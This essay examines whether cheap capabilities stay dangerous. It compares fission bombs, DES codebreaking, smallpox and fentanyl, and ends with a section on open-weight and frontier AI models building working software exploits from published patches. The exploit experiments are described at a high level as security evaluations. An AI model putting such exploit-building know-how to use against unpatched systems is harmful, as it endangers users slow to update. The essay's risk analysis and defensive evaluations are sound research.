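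The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence. Government reviewers still withhold most of the report, so outsiders have to rely on the laboratory's account of the result. The participants were also unusually able. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, and put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

But they may also have taken longer than necessary. They chose a harder kind of weapon over a simpler one they could have finished much sooner, partly because the harder problem appealed to them as scientists. Two reviewers of the project, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

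C. R. Henry, who wrote the report's cost estimate, assumed a complex that could produce five to ten weapons a year and found that plutonium would be the major expense. The plants to make it would cost about $60 million to build, perhaps $600 million in today's money, and another $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. In the exercise, the imaginary country's treasury ruled that it could afford only one fissile material, either plutonium or enriched uranium. So although two or three good physicists could do the design, making the material was a large industrial project.

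### South Africa's six bombs

A real programme, South Africa's, ran into the same problem a decade later. The country mined plenty of uranium but had to enrich it, which means raising the proportion of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. In 1970, it began building a plant to do this. The plant's method was inefficient, and The National Interest's *How South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons (And Then Gave Them Up)* describes the resulting weapons-grade uranium as very expensive.

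South African engineers finished their first full-scale device in 1977, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Seven years after construction of the enrichment plant began, it had still not produced enough highly enriched uranium for the device. The engineers therefore loaded it with depleted uranium, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion, for a rehearsal planned for that August. They hoped to carry out a real test in 1978. Soviet and American satellites spotted the test site, and South Africa called off the tests under diplomatic pressure. Its engineers later scrapped the device.

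South Africa built six bombs. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that each would have yielded 10 to 18 kilotons, close to the estimated range for the Hiroshima bomb. Enger (2008), in a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, judges that the government probably meant them only as a deterrent. The government ended the programme in 1989, with a seventh bomb unfinished, and President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled in February 1990. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* describes South Africa as the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up.

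South Africa's uranium was the first official sign of its nuclear weapons. Kelley (2020) recounts that the country declared hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but President de Klerk did not admit that the weapons programme had existed until March 1993. Other governments had suspected it since the 1970s. So fissile material is easier to notice than design work, but a determined country can still build an arsenal before outsiders can prove it.

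### Skill, politics and treaties

Scarce material is only part of the explanation. Building a bomb also takes what sociologists call tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire through practice and working with experienced colleagues. After the war, many people believed that a few pieces of paper could pass the secret of the bomb to another country, which Frank thought was naive. He argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding is much harder to transfer. Dobson and Selden produced a convincing set of plans, but they never had to make the parts or work out why one had failed.

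South Africa seems to have acquired the skill to build the simplest kind of bomb faster than the material, since its engineers had a device ready before they had enough uranium for it. A state can hire hundreds of specialists and let them learn from mistakes. A small group working in secret would find that much harder, so the need for tacit knowledge may be a bigger obstacle for terrorists than for governments.

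For governments, politics may matter more than skill or material. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count roughly ten technologically advanced countries that know how to produce fissile material but have not built weapons. Some rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection, and any of them would risk sanctions or an attack if it tried to build a bomb. South Africa built its weapons while apartheid was isolating it internationally, and gave them up as that isolation was ending, though it still had the uranium and expertise.

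The effect of treaties is harder to separate from the scarcity of material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear facilities. Inspectors check records, seals and cameras to verify that nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium. They could not track knowledge of bomb design this way, because people can carry it in their heads. The treaty works as well as it does partly because a bomb also requires material that inspectors can measure.

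Treaties and diplomatic pressure have little effect on terrorist groups. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear weapons, but as far as Bostrom knows, no such group has ever had one. The main obstacle is probably a lack of nuclear material, followed by a lack of skill. Selden thought a terrorist group could build a bomb, but only with substantial technical ability and resources.

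### What a cheap bomb would have meant

The fission bomb is good evidence that an old technology can stay dangerous. But fission bombs never became cheap and widely available, so they can't show what happens when a dangerous technology does. Supercomputers did become cheap, but their new owners could do little harm with them. Neither technology is a precedent for the AI that people fear, which would be both cheap and highly destructive. Illicit fentanyl is a closer precedent, although each dose usually harms only the person who takes it.

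Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that one real similarity between the two technologies is their need for scarce physical inputs. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and training an advanced AI model needs large numbers of advanced chips. But chips are a weaker bottleneck than fissile material, because each new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, while people can copy a model without limit once it is trained.

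Klyman and Piliero also note that civilian reactors can run without the processes that produce bomb-grade material, so those processes can be a warning sign of weapons work. Nothing similar separates safe AI from dangerous AI, because the same model might help one person develop a drug and another make a nerve agent. Reactors, fuel and scientists are also hard to move across a border unnoticed, unlike an AI model's files.

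No country has lived with cheap nuclear weapons, so Bostrom uses a thought experiment. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines what would have happened if Szilard had then discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. Even if the government had closed every physics department, someone would have leaked or rediscovered the secret. Officials might then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live under constant surveillance and face harsh punishment for keeping the banned materials. In the pessimistic version, society collapses into civil wars fought with nuclear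 weapons.

The expected number of attackers with fission bombs is the number of people who could build one multiplied by the fraction of them who would use it. If ten million people could build a bomb and one in 100,000 of them wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 100 attackers. Today, almost no one outside governments can build one, so the few people who would want to use one can't.

How hard a weapon is to make matters too. Bostrom thinks civilisation might cope if a small bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make, because most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same team could instead make a disease that killed billions from a single release, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

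The fraction of people who would act is the most uncertain part of the argument. Easy ways to kill dozens of people already exist, and hardly anyone uses them, so the fraction may be very small. But if each attacker could destroy a city, even a very small fraction would do unbearable damage. "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard," Bostrom writes. His story shows how much the world's safety has depended on fissile material being scarce. He leaves open whether any real technology will be as easy to misuse as the imaginary one.

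In Toner's example, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinks over time, so the barrier to building one falls gradually. If the amount halved every year, it would be about a thousandth of the original after ten years. Controls would work well at first, and governments might wrongly conclude that they would keep working. The barrier can fail this way even if nobody breaks the rules or makes a sudden discovery.

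A gradual decline also gives governments time to prepare, as Toner wants them to do with AI, but how much that time helps depends on the defences they can build in it. Her example fits the argument poorly because no good defence against nuclear weapons exists. Ten years' notice of cheap ones would help only a little. Governments could build shelters or move people out of city centres, at enormous cost.

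### Whether new technology is lowering the barriers

Parts of a nuclear programme have become easier, although the amount of uranium a bomb needs has not kept falling. Allison and Herzog describe a race between technologies that help a country build weapons in secret and technologies that help others catch it. The first group includes powerful computers, 3D printing, automated machining and AI models. AI models might explain techniques to less experienced staff and so make up for some of the tacit knowledge they lack. The second group now includes daily commercial satellite images, sensors that detect heat from reactors, and software that searches trade records for suspicious purchases.

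AI help with bomb design probably matters less than it seems. The Livermore physicists designed one with a library and the computers of the 1960s. Outsiders already struggle to detect the final stage of building a weapon, because it can be done in a small laboratory. They are more likely to notice the production of fissile material, which needs large facilities or gives off detectable emissions. AI would do more to spread nuclear weapons if it made those facilities smaller, easier to run or easier to hide. Allison and Herzog think AI and 3D printing together might help a country make parts it could not legally import, but they don't claim this has happened.

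Others are less worried. Montgomery argued in 2025 that governments may struggle to adopt new technologies in their nuclear programmes, just as weak institutions and missing know-how slowed earlier ones. Allison and Herzog cite this argument and reply that AI is already in general use, so most countries will have people who know how to work with it. Their reply is convincing for software but less so for enrichment plants, which somebody still has to build and keep running.

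Allison and Herzog modelled how the race might go with two scores, *P* for a country's ability to evade detection and *D* for the ability of others to detect it. They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, because most experts think detection is ahead. *P* then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while *D* jumps each time governments improve their monitoring. Once *P* overtakes *D*, most secret attempts go undetected. In the basic version, countries make attempts at a rate of one every twenty years. In another version, they try more often once evasion is far enough ahead.

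| Initial doubling time of *P* | Ordinary upgrades to detection | Large, early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, with more attempts when evasion is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | Under 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

*Expected number of undetected attempts over ten years, in Allison and Herzog's scenarios.*

The results in the first column depend mostly on how many years evasion is ahead. In the slowest case, *P* overtakes *D* after about 6.3 years, which leaves 3.7 years of the decade. Monitors still catch a tenth of the attempts in that period, so the expected number of undetected attempts is 3.7 × 0.05 × 0.9, or about 0.17. In the fastest case, *P* overtakes *D* after about a year, too early for even the large upgrades to make much difference.

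Allison and Herzog offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts, and the outcome depends largely on their assumptions. *P* can rise to 120, but even the large upgrades raise *D* only to 82, so evasion must eventually outpace detection. The model also uses one score for everything that helps a country evade detection. AI may speed up design work far more than it helps to hide an enrichment plant, in which case monitors would keep their lead longer than the faster scenarios imply.

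The historical record cannot show how often countries succeed with secret nuclear programmes, because it leaves out any programme that nobody has found. Allison and Herzog count four that outsiders have uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Inspectors had largely missed Iraq's until 1991.

Allison and Herzog think detection probably still has the advantage. A cheaper or less visible way to make fissile material would do far more to change that than better advice about bomb design.

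## What decides whether a cheap capability stays dangerous

Fissile material is so hard to make that few countries have fission bombs. Illicit fentanyl is much easier to make, and it still kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. Codebreaking computers also spread widely, but they stopped being much of a threat because ciphers improved. A few features explain these differences, and we can look for them in any AI capability.

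### Relative and absolute hazards

An attacker's fixed capability is a relative hazard if the expected harm from one attack falls towards zero as everyone else's capabilities improve. It is an absolute hazard if the expected harm stays the same however much they improve.

Let *h* be the expected harm from one attack, *a* the attacker's capability and *d* the capability of defenders or rivals. If a hazard is purely relative, *h* depends only on the attacker's lead, *a* − *d*, and if it is purely absolute, only on whether *a* has reached some threshold *T*.

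In the earlier example, an individual gets capability X four years after the laboratory does. If X is a relative hazard and defenders are using the laboratory's latest model, the individual can do little harm with it. If X is an absolute hazard, the individual can do as much harm as the laboratory could have done in year 1.

Few dangers are purely relative or absolute, partly because an attack has several stages. A criminal who wants to shut down a hospital's computers has to break into them first, which gets harder as the hospital's security improves. But once the computers stop, patients may die no matter how good everyone's software is.

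Targets also differ in how well they are defended. Suppose 95 per cent of organisations keep their defences up to date and 5 per cent never do. As defences improve, the expected harm from attacking a random organisation falls to a twentieth of its original level and then stops falling. But an attacker who can tell which organisations have fallen behind can still expect to do as much harm per attack as before. So *d* has to measure the protection people are actually using, which may be years behind the best available.

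Five questions help to predict what will happen to a dangerous capability as it gets cheaper.

### Does the harm depend on being ahead?

In some contests, only the better performer gains. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a court case, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. An old AI model loses much of its value there once the other side has a better one. Being ahead may help far less against a poison, because finding a cure is a separate problem from making the poison and may be much harder. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one.

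A better model protects defenders only if they can put it to use. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that attacking is often easier, because attackers can exploit an existing weakness while defenders have to coordinate many people and systems. It adds that people with poor internet access or little technical knowledge may be unable to use AI to defend themselves. The paper supports these claims with examples and does not measure how often attackers win.

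Defenders can also benefit more than attackers when both have the same tools. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, point to automated bug-finding programs such as fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it fail. These programs have long found flaws on a scale people can't match, and anyone can download them. But they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the software they are testing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once take major shopping sites offline. They also expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

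### Does the attacker still lack something scarce?

A cheap capability does little harm if the people who get it still lack something else they need. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares an attacker to someone climbing a ladder towards a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The rungs are the things they need, such as money, materials, skill and access. AI adds some rungs, but others may still be missing. For example, it can write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts the source, or explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges.

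Different actors start with different rungs, so it makes little sense to say that a scarce complement is missing without saying for whom.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies this idea strictly in counting the people who could end civilisation. He includes only those who can both obtain a suitable weapon and deliver it on a large enough scale. Designs for nuclear weapons are fairly well known, but he counts only two people who could end civilisation with them, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

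This kind of protection lasts only as long as the missing ingredient stays scarce. AI can replace some skills, and an attacker may be able to buy others. Criminals who can't break into a company's network, for instance, can pay someone who already has. Materials are harder to replace, and governments can make them scarcer. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend tracking dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

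### Can the targets adapt, and how fast?

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. This doesn't require stopping the capability from spreading. A bank that adds a second check to large transfers has adapted to fraud, even if the fraudsters' tools are as good and as common as before.

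The speed of adaptation matters as much as whether it is possible. If a capability takes six months to go from the frontier to free download, a defence that takes two years to install will arrive a year and a half late. Toner suggests gaining time by delaying wide release, and by forecasting dangerous capabilities before they appear so that work on defences can start sooner.

Inventing a defence is only part of the job. Sotos lists what has to happen if an engineered disease is released and people have not already been vaccinated. Doctors have to detect the outbreak and identify the agent, researchers have to develop and test a remedy, manufacturers may have to produce billions of doses, and officials have to decide to act in time. A delay at any stage could let the disease take hold.

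Sotos also argues that the danger could continue even if defenders eventually counter every attack. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, people could be at risk for a million years. That assumes each defence works against only one attack. Toner favours defences that cover many threats, such as antiviral drugs that work against a broad range of viruses. Such a drug could greatly shorten the period of risk, though it would still have to reach patients.

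### How much harm does one success do?

When each successful attack does limited harm, people can learn from it. A bank can compensate the victim of a new kind of fraud, work out what happened and warn other customers. A pandemic that killed a large part of the population would leave far less opportunity to learn.

Small harms can add up to a very large total, as they have with fentanyl, so a capability can be dangerous even if each successful misuse does little harm. The harm from one misuse can also change as society does. Breaking into one company's computers does more damage if thousands of other businesses depend on that company's software.

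### Can anyone undo the spread?

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, even if its capabilities turn out to be more dangerous than expected. The American government faced a similar problem with encryption software, which it feared would help criminals hide their communications. It restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code for an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

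That example also shows why irreversible spread isn't necessarily bad. It matters most when a capability is harmful, attackers already have everything else they need, and targets adapt slowly. Governments can then protect the targets or restrict other ingredients, but they can't make the capability rare again.

### A simple model of yearly harm

We can combine most of these considerations in a simple formula:

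expected yearly harm = number of able actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these four factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Its estimates are based on the judgements of human experts and of language models playing experts. For seven of the nine, the estimates implied that the AI systems of the time raised the expected harm, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The human experts, who assessed only one of the nine, disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

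The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people can carry out some attack, each tries ten times a year, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That makes 100 successes and $5 million of damage a year. Now suppose the number of people who can carry out the attack grows tenfold every year, while attempts per person and damage per success stay the same.

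| Year | Able actors | Chance of success that would keep harm at $5 million | Yearly harm if the chance only halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | $5 million |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $25 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $125 million |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $625 million |

To hold the harm constant, defenders have to cut attackers' chance of success tenfold every year. If they only halve it each year, which might look like good progress to a security team, the harm still grows fivefold a year.

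Each further tenfold cut is also likely to be harder. If defenders work by repairing vulnerable systems, they may leave a tenth exposed after the first year, a hundredth after the second and a thousandth after the third. The last ones are likely to belong to people who have the least money and expertise, or who don't know they have a problem.

The number of able attackers can't grow tenfold every year for long. Starting from 1,000, it would exceed the world's population within seven years. A tenfold fall in the price of AI also may not produce ten times as many able attackers, because price may not have been what was stopping people. If every attacker also needs a scarce material, the number may hardly grow.

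### When one success is a catastrophe

An average works well for harms like fraud, which happen many thousands of times a year, but it is much less informative about rare disasters. An expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year could mean 10,000 deaths every year, or a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of ten million deaths. People can learn from experience how to reduce a steady toll, but a rare disaster may come without warning.

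For a catastrophe, it is more useful to work out the chance of at least one success. Let *N* be the number of able people and *q* the chance that any one of them carries out a successful attack in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that all of them fail or never try is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

If there are a million able people and each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 63 per cent. It is below 100 per cent because the average of one success a year includes some years with several successes and others with none.

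| Able people | Chance of at least one success in a year | Median time to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 690 years |
| 10,000 | 1% | About 69 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | About 7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | About 8 months |
| 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% | About 25 days |

*Each person has a one-in-a-million chance per year.*

The median times come from Sotos's formula, which for small chances is roughly 0.7 divided by *N* × *q*. To estimate how many people might one day be able to misuse biotechnology, he counted the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. Almost 180,000 names appeared on at least five papers. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence (2021)* gives each of 180,000 people (*N*) a one-in-a-million yearly chance (*q*) of creating a civilisation-ending plague, and gets a median of 3.8 years before one of them does.

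That figure rests on assumptions too uncertain for a forecast. Publishing papers on genetics doesn't show that someone could make such a plague, and Sotos says far fewer people were engineering artificial organisms. The one-in-a-million chance is also an assumption. The calculation is more useful for showing how much a barrier can help. If making the plague cost $1 billion, the 2021 paper estimates that only 2,755 people and families could afford it, and the median rises to 251 years.

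A small yearly risk becomes large if it continues. A 1 per cent chance every year means a chance of about 63 per cent over a century. If a million people have the capability, the yearly risk from each person would have to be about one in a billion to keep the total yearly risk down to one in a thousand.

Regulators in some industries demand very low failure rates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites an American aviation rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. But aviation regulators can inspect aircraft and their maintenance records, while nobody can inspect the intentions of a million strangers.

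### What the arithmetic leaves out

The biggest simplification is treating everyone as equally likely to attack, when most people able to do serious harm would never try and a few might be determined to. Suppose the average chance among a million people is one in a million because one of them is certain to succeed and the others would never attack. The chance of a catastrophe that year is then 100 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent that equal, independent chances would give. Preventing it would depend on finding or stopping that one person, and slightly improving everyone else's behaviour would not help.

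The formula for at least one success also treats attacks as independent, but many may depend on the same flaw. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain technique works. If it does, each of a million people has a one-in-100,000 chance of using it successfully each year; otherwise nobody can. The average is still one success a year, but the chance of any success falls to about 10 per cent. In a year when the technique works, there would be about ten successes, and a society that could recover from one might not recover from ten.

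The four factors in the harm formula also affect one another. Successful attacks attract imitators, but they also prompt victims to improve their defences. Fraudsters compete for a limited number of victims, so ten times as many fraudsters may not steal ten times as much.

Some of the harm would also have happened without AI. Researchers call the extra help a tool gives an attacker "uplift", and they have to measure it against what the attacker could have done with older tools. Murray and colleagues therefore start by estimating the risk with little or no use of AI. They don't claim that their method suits harms that build up gradually through society, such as disruption to the labour market.

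### Breaking DES

Codebreaking is a clear example of a relative hazard, though the history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows that even this case is mixed. The US government adopted DES in 1977 to protect sensitive but unclassified information. It used a 56-bit key, which has about 72 quadrillion possible values. Officials expected DES to withstand any practical attack during its anticipated life of 15 years, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2004).

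By the late 1990s, critics doubted that the Data Encryption Standard (DES) was still safe. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (1998), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, set out to disprove official claims that decrypting a single message would take months and multimillion-dollar computers. It built a machine for less than $250,000 in under a year. In July 1998, the machine tried 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a test message in 56 hours. The previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

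EFF was somewhat lucky, since the machine found the right key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. Trying all of them would have taken nine or ten days, which was still fast enough to be a practical threat.

Longer keys removed that threat for new messages. At the speed of EFF's machine, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10^20 years. A machine a billion times faster would still need more than 100 billion years. An attacker might find some other weakness in a cipher or steal the key, but buying more machines like EFF's would not help.

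But the fix spread slowly. NIST approved a stronger replacement in 2001, but the government did not withdraw DES until 2005 (NIST, 2005). Many users had moved to Triple DES, an interim cipher that applies DES with three keys. NIST scheduled its Triple DES specification for withdrawal in January 2024, more than 25 years after EFF's demonstration.

An eavesdropper who recorded a DES message in 1990 could keep it until decryption became affordable. The sender could use a better cipher for later messages, but that wouldn't protect the recorded one. Cheap codebreaking is therefore an absolute hazard for recorded messages, though the harm depends on how long the secret matters. Instructions for a share purchase may be worthless the next day, while an informant's name could still put someone in danger decades later.

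### Smallpox and fading immunity

Smallpox shows that a danger can grow again even if the attacker's tools don't improve. The most common form of the disease killed about three in ten people who caught it. Vaccination eliminated smallpox in one country after another, and the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980. Routine vaccination then stopped, so most people alive today have never had the vaccine. The virus officially survives in only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

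Suppose a patient with a virus would infect five others in a population with no immunity. If 80 per cent of people are immune, each patient infects only one other on average, and the outbreak doesn't grow. If only 10 per cent are immune, the same virus spreads from each patient to 4.5 others on average, and a single case leads to more than 1,800 new cases in the fifth round of infection alone.

This simple calculation leaves out isolation, vaccination during the outbreak and changes in people's behaviour. Doctors can also vaccinate people shortly after exposure, and the United States keeps a large stockpile of vaccine. A country can use a stockpile to restore some of its lost immunity, but only if officials detect the outbreak and distribute the vaccine quickly. Poorer countries with smaller stockpiles would find this harder.

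Targets that adapted to a threat once may not stay protected. Immunity to smallpox fades when people stop vaccinating, and they had good reason to stop once the disease was eradicated. A cipher with longer keys, by contrast, doesn't weaken when people stop thinking about codebreakers. Where a defence does fade, somebody may have to keep paying for it for as long as the threat exists, even during long periods when it seems unnecessary.

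### The historical cases compared

The table applies the five questions to the historical cases. For antibiotics, the "targets" are bacteria, and a success is a cure.

| Case | Does the effect depend on being ahead? | What users still lack | Can targets adapt? | Effect of one success | Can anyone undo the spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old supercomputers, nuclear weapons design | No | Fissile material or test data | Hardly | Potentially a better nuclear weapon | No |
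| Old supercomputers, conventional weapons | Partly | Engines, materials and engineers | Yes, with countermeasures | Varies by weapon | No |
| Codebreaking machines, new messages | Yes | Nothing | Yes, with longer keys | Loss of a secret | No |
| Codebreaking machines, recorded messages | No | Nothing | No | Loss of a secret | No |
| Generic medicines | No | Often a prescription | Little | Usually a benefit, occasionally serious harm | Partly, because sellers can withdraw a drug |
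| Illicit fentanyl | No | Nothing | Partly, with naloxone | Usually one death at most | No |
| Antibiotics | Yes, ahead of resistance | Sometimes a prescription | Yes, often within years | A cured infection | Partly, by limiting prescriptions |
| Basic fission bomb | No | Fissile material | Hardly | Potentially a destroyed city | Partly, as South Africa showed |
| Smallpox | Partly, ahead of immunity | The virus | Yes, but immunity fades | Potentially an epidemic | Eradication ended natural spread |

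Fentanyl and recorded messages are the only cases in which attackers have everything they need and can do harm without being ahead of others. In both, one success does limited damage. None of these cases combines easy access and slow adaptation with a success that could destroy a city or start a pandemic.

Nine chosen cases can't establish a general law. Some entries also depend on time and place. For example, people are more likely to survive a fentanyl overdose in a city where many carry naloxone, and in 2000 codebreakers had a better chance against a company that still used DES than against one that had switched.

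### Why AI has no single answer

The most serious objection to the comparison may be that it treats AI as one capability. A fission bomb has one main use, but a general-purpose AI model might write software, explain a laboratory method and impersonate a customer's bank. Corsi and colleagues point out that the same system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

CSIS finds similarly large differences between fields. Hacking happens almost entirely on computers, so a model can carry out much of an attack itself. Someone making a biological weapon still needs materials and laboratory work, and a nuclear programme needs far more. A model that fell behind the frontier three years ago might be harmless in one of these fields and still dangerous in another.

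The objection is right, so we have to ask the five questions separately for each kind of harm, and often for each kind of attacker. But we also have to consider the answers together. Murray and colleagues warn that a capability that looks safe by itself may become dangerous when combined with another. Publishing a model's weights also releases all its abilities at once. If one of them is an absolute hazard and attackers need nothing scarce to use it, the model could remain dangerous even after every other threat had faded.

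## Hacking with older and downloadable models

Of the dangers people expect from AI, hacking probably has the most adaptable targets. Programmers can fix a faulty program, whereas doctors can't alter the human body so that fentanyl stops working on it. If everyone fixed faults promptly, hacking would be close to a pure relative hazard, and an old model would become nearly harmless soon after defenders got a better one. Since late August 2026, anyone has been able to download a model that can build working attacks on popular software, so there is now some evidence of how far this holds in practice.

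### What a patch closes

Many attacks rely on a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner never intended. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, and a patch corrects it. Once the owner installs the patch, the exploit stops working, no matter who wrote it or which AI model helped. In spring 2026, Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had shared with only a few organisations, to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and then fixed them. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, the security specialist Schneier (2026) points out that attackers will never be able to use those flaws again.

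*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* (Tsarimi, 2026) describes a small test by the security company Enclave. The testers gave a cheap open-weight model 15 targets, 11 of them vulnerable and four already fixed. The model broke into all 11, at a total cost of $4.65, and into none of the four. In five of the 11 cases, it got in by a route the testers had not planned. Even after a known flaw is patched, a program may contain others that nobody has noticed.

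Defenders with a better model can still find and fix the flaws that a weaker model can find. Suppose an old model can find 100 flaws in a program, and a newer one can find the same 100 and 200 more. If the owner fixes all 300, the old model finds nothing, even if the program still has flaws that some future model could find. In practice, a newer model can miss some flaws that an older one finds, and programmers keep adding new code. The old model therefore stays useless only while somebody keeps checking each new version of the program with a better model.

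Somebody also has to write, test and release each patch, and then the owners have to install it. In *a year to fix security*, the programmer jyn argues that frontier models can now find and fix flaws faster than people, and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes. Some systems never get the fixes because the manufacturer has gone out of business, the owner doesn't know there is a problem, or the machine runs something that nobody is willing to interrupt.

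### The patch gap

Attackers can also study the changes in a published patch to find the flaw it fixed, then attack people who have not updated yet. The time between a fix becoming public and users installing it is called the patch gap.

Turning a patch into an exploit used to take rare expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, published in June 2026, presents evidence that frontier models have largely removed that obstacle. Given 18 recent Firefox security patches, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits without help. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. An attacker would still have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

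An example with invented numbers shows why speed matters. Suppose 5 per cent of a program's users never install patches, and each week half of the other users who still need a patch install it. An exploit that takes 12 weeks to build works on about 5 per cent of users, one that takes four weeks works on 11 per cent, and one that takes two days works on 83 per cent. The additional users exposed to faster attackers are those who would have updated eventually, since people who never update are exposed to slow attackers too.

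Mythos Preview was a frontier model, but the Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) describes a later, similar experiment by Epoch AI with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox and access to the public code changes made after that version came out. For each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built an attack that could read files on a user's computer when the user visited a web page. It needed 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000.

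Six versions in under six weeks is about one a week, and browsers usually update themselves. Most software has a much longer patch gap. A model that can exploit a browser's short patch gap using only public information should have far more time to attack office servers or factory equipment, if it can find a suitable flaw.

Each of the six attacks relied on published fixes and on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered every time. Mozilla fixed that flaw in the 27 October version, after Epoch AI reported it. That one fix broke all six attacks for anyone who installed the update. Epoch AI recommends shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

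The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser, even after the researchers had spent about $100,000. Anthropic had more success with a smaller version of GLM-5.3, which combined two publicly known Chrome flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic's researchers had told the model which flaws to use, while Epoch AI's model had to find them itself. This may explain much of the difference in cost, and it suggests that downloadable models still struggle to choose a usable flaw in a well-maintained target.

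The patch gap, the delay between a patch's release and its installation, limits how well newer models can protect against older ones. When a frontier model finds a flaw, the resulting patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also gives users of older models a clue to something they could not have found themselves. Defenders are still better off in the long run because repaired flaws stay repaired, but a burst of discoveries releases many such clues at once and can make the following weeks more dangerous for anyone slow to update.

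### How far downloadable models trail in hacking

The best public measurement of the lag in hacking skill comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to find which earlier closed models had done equally well.

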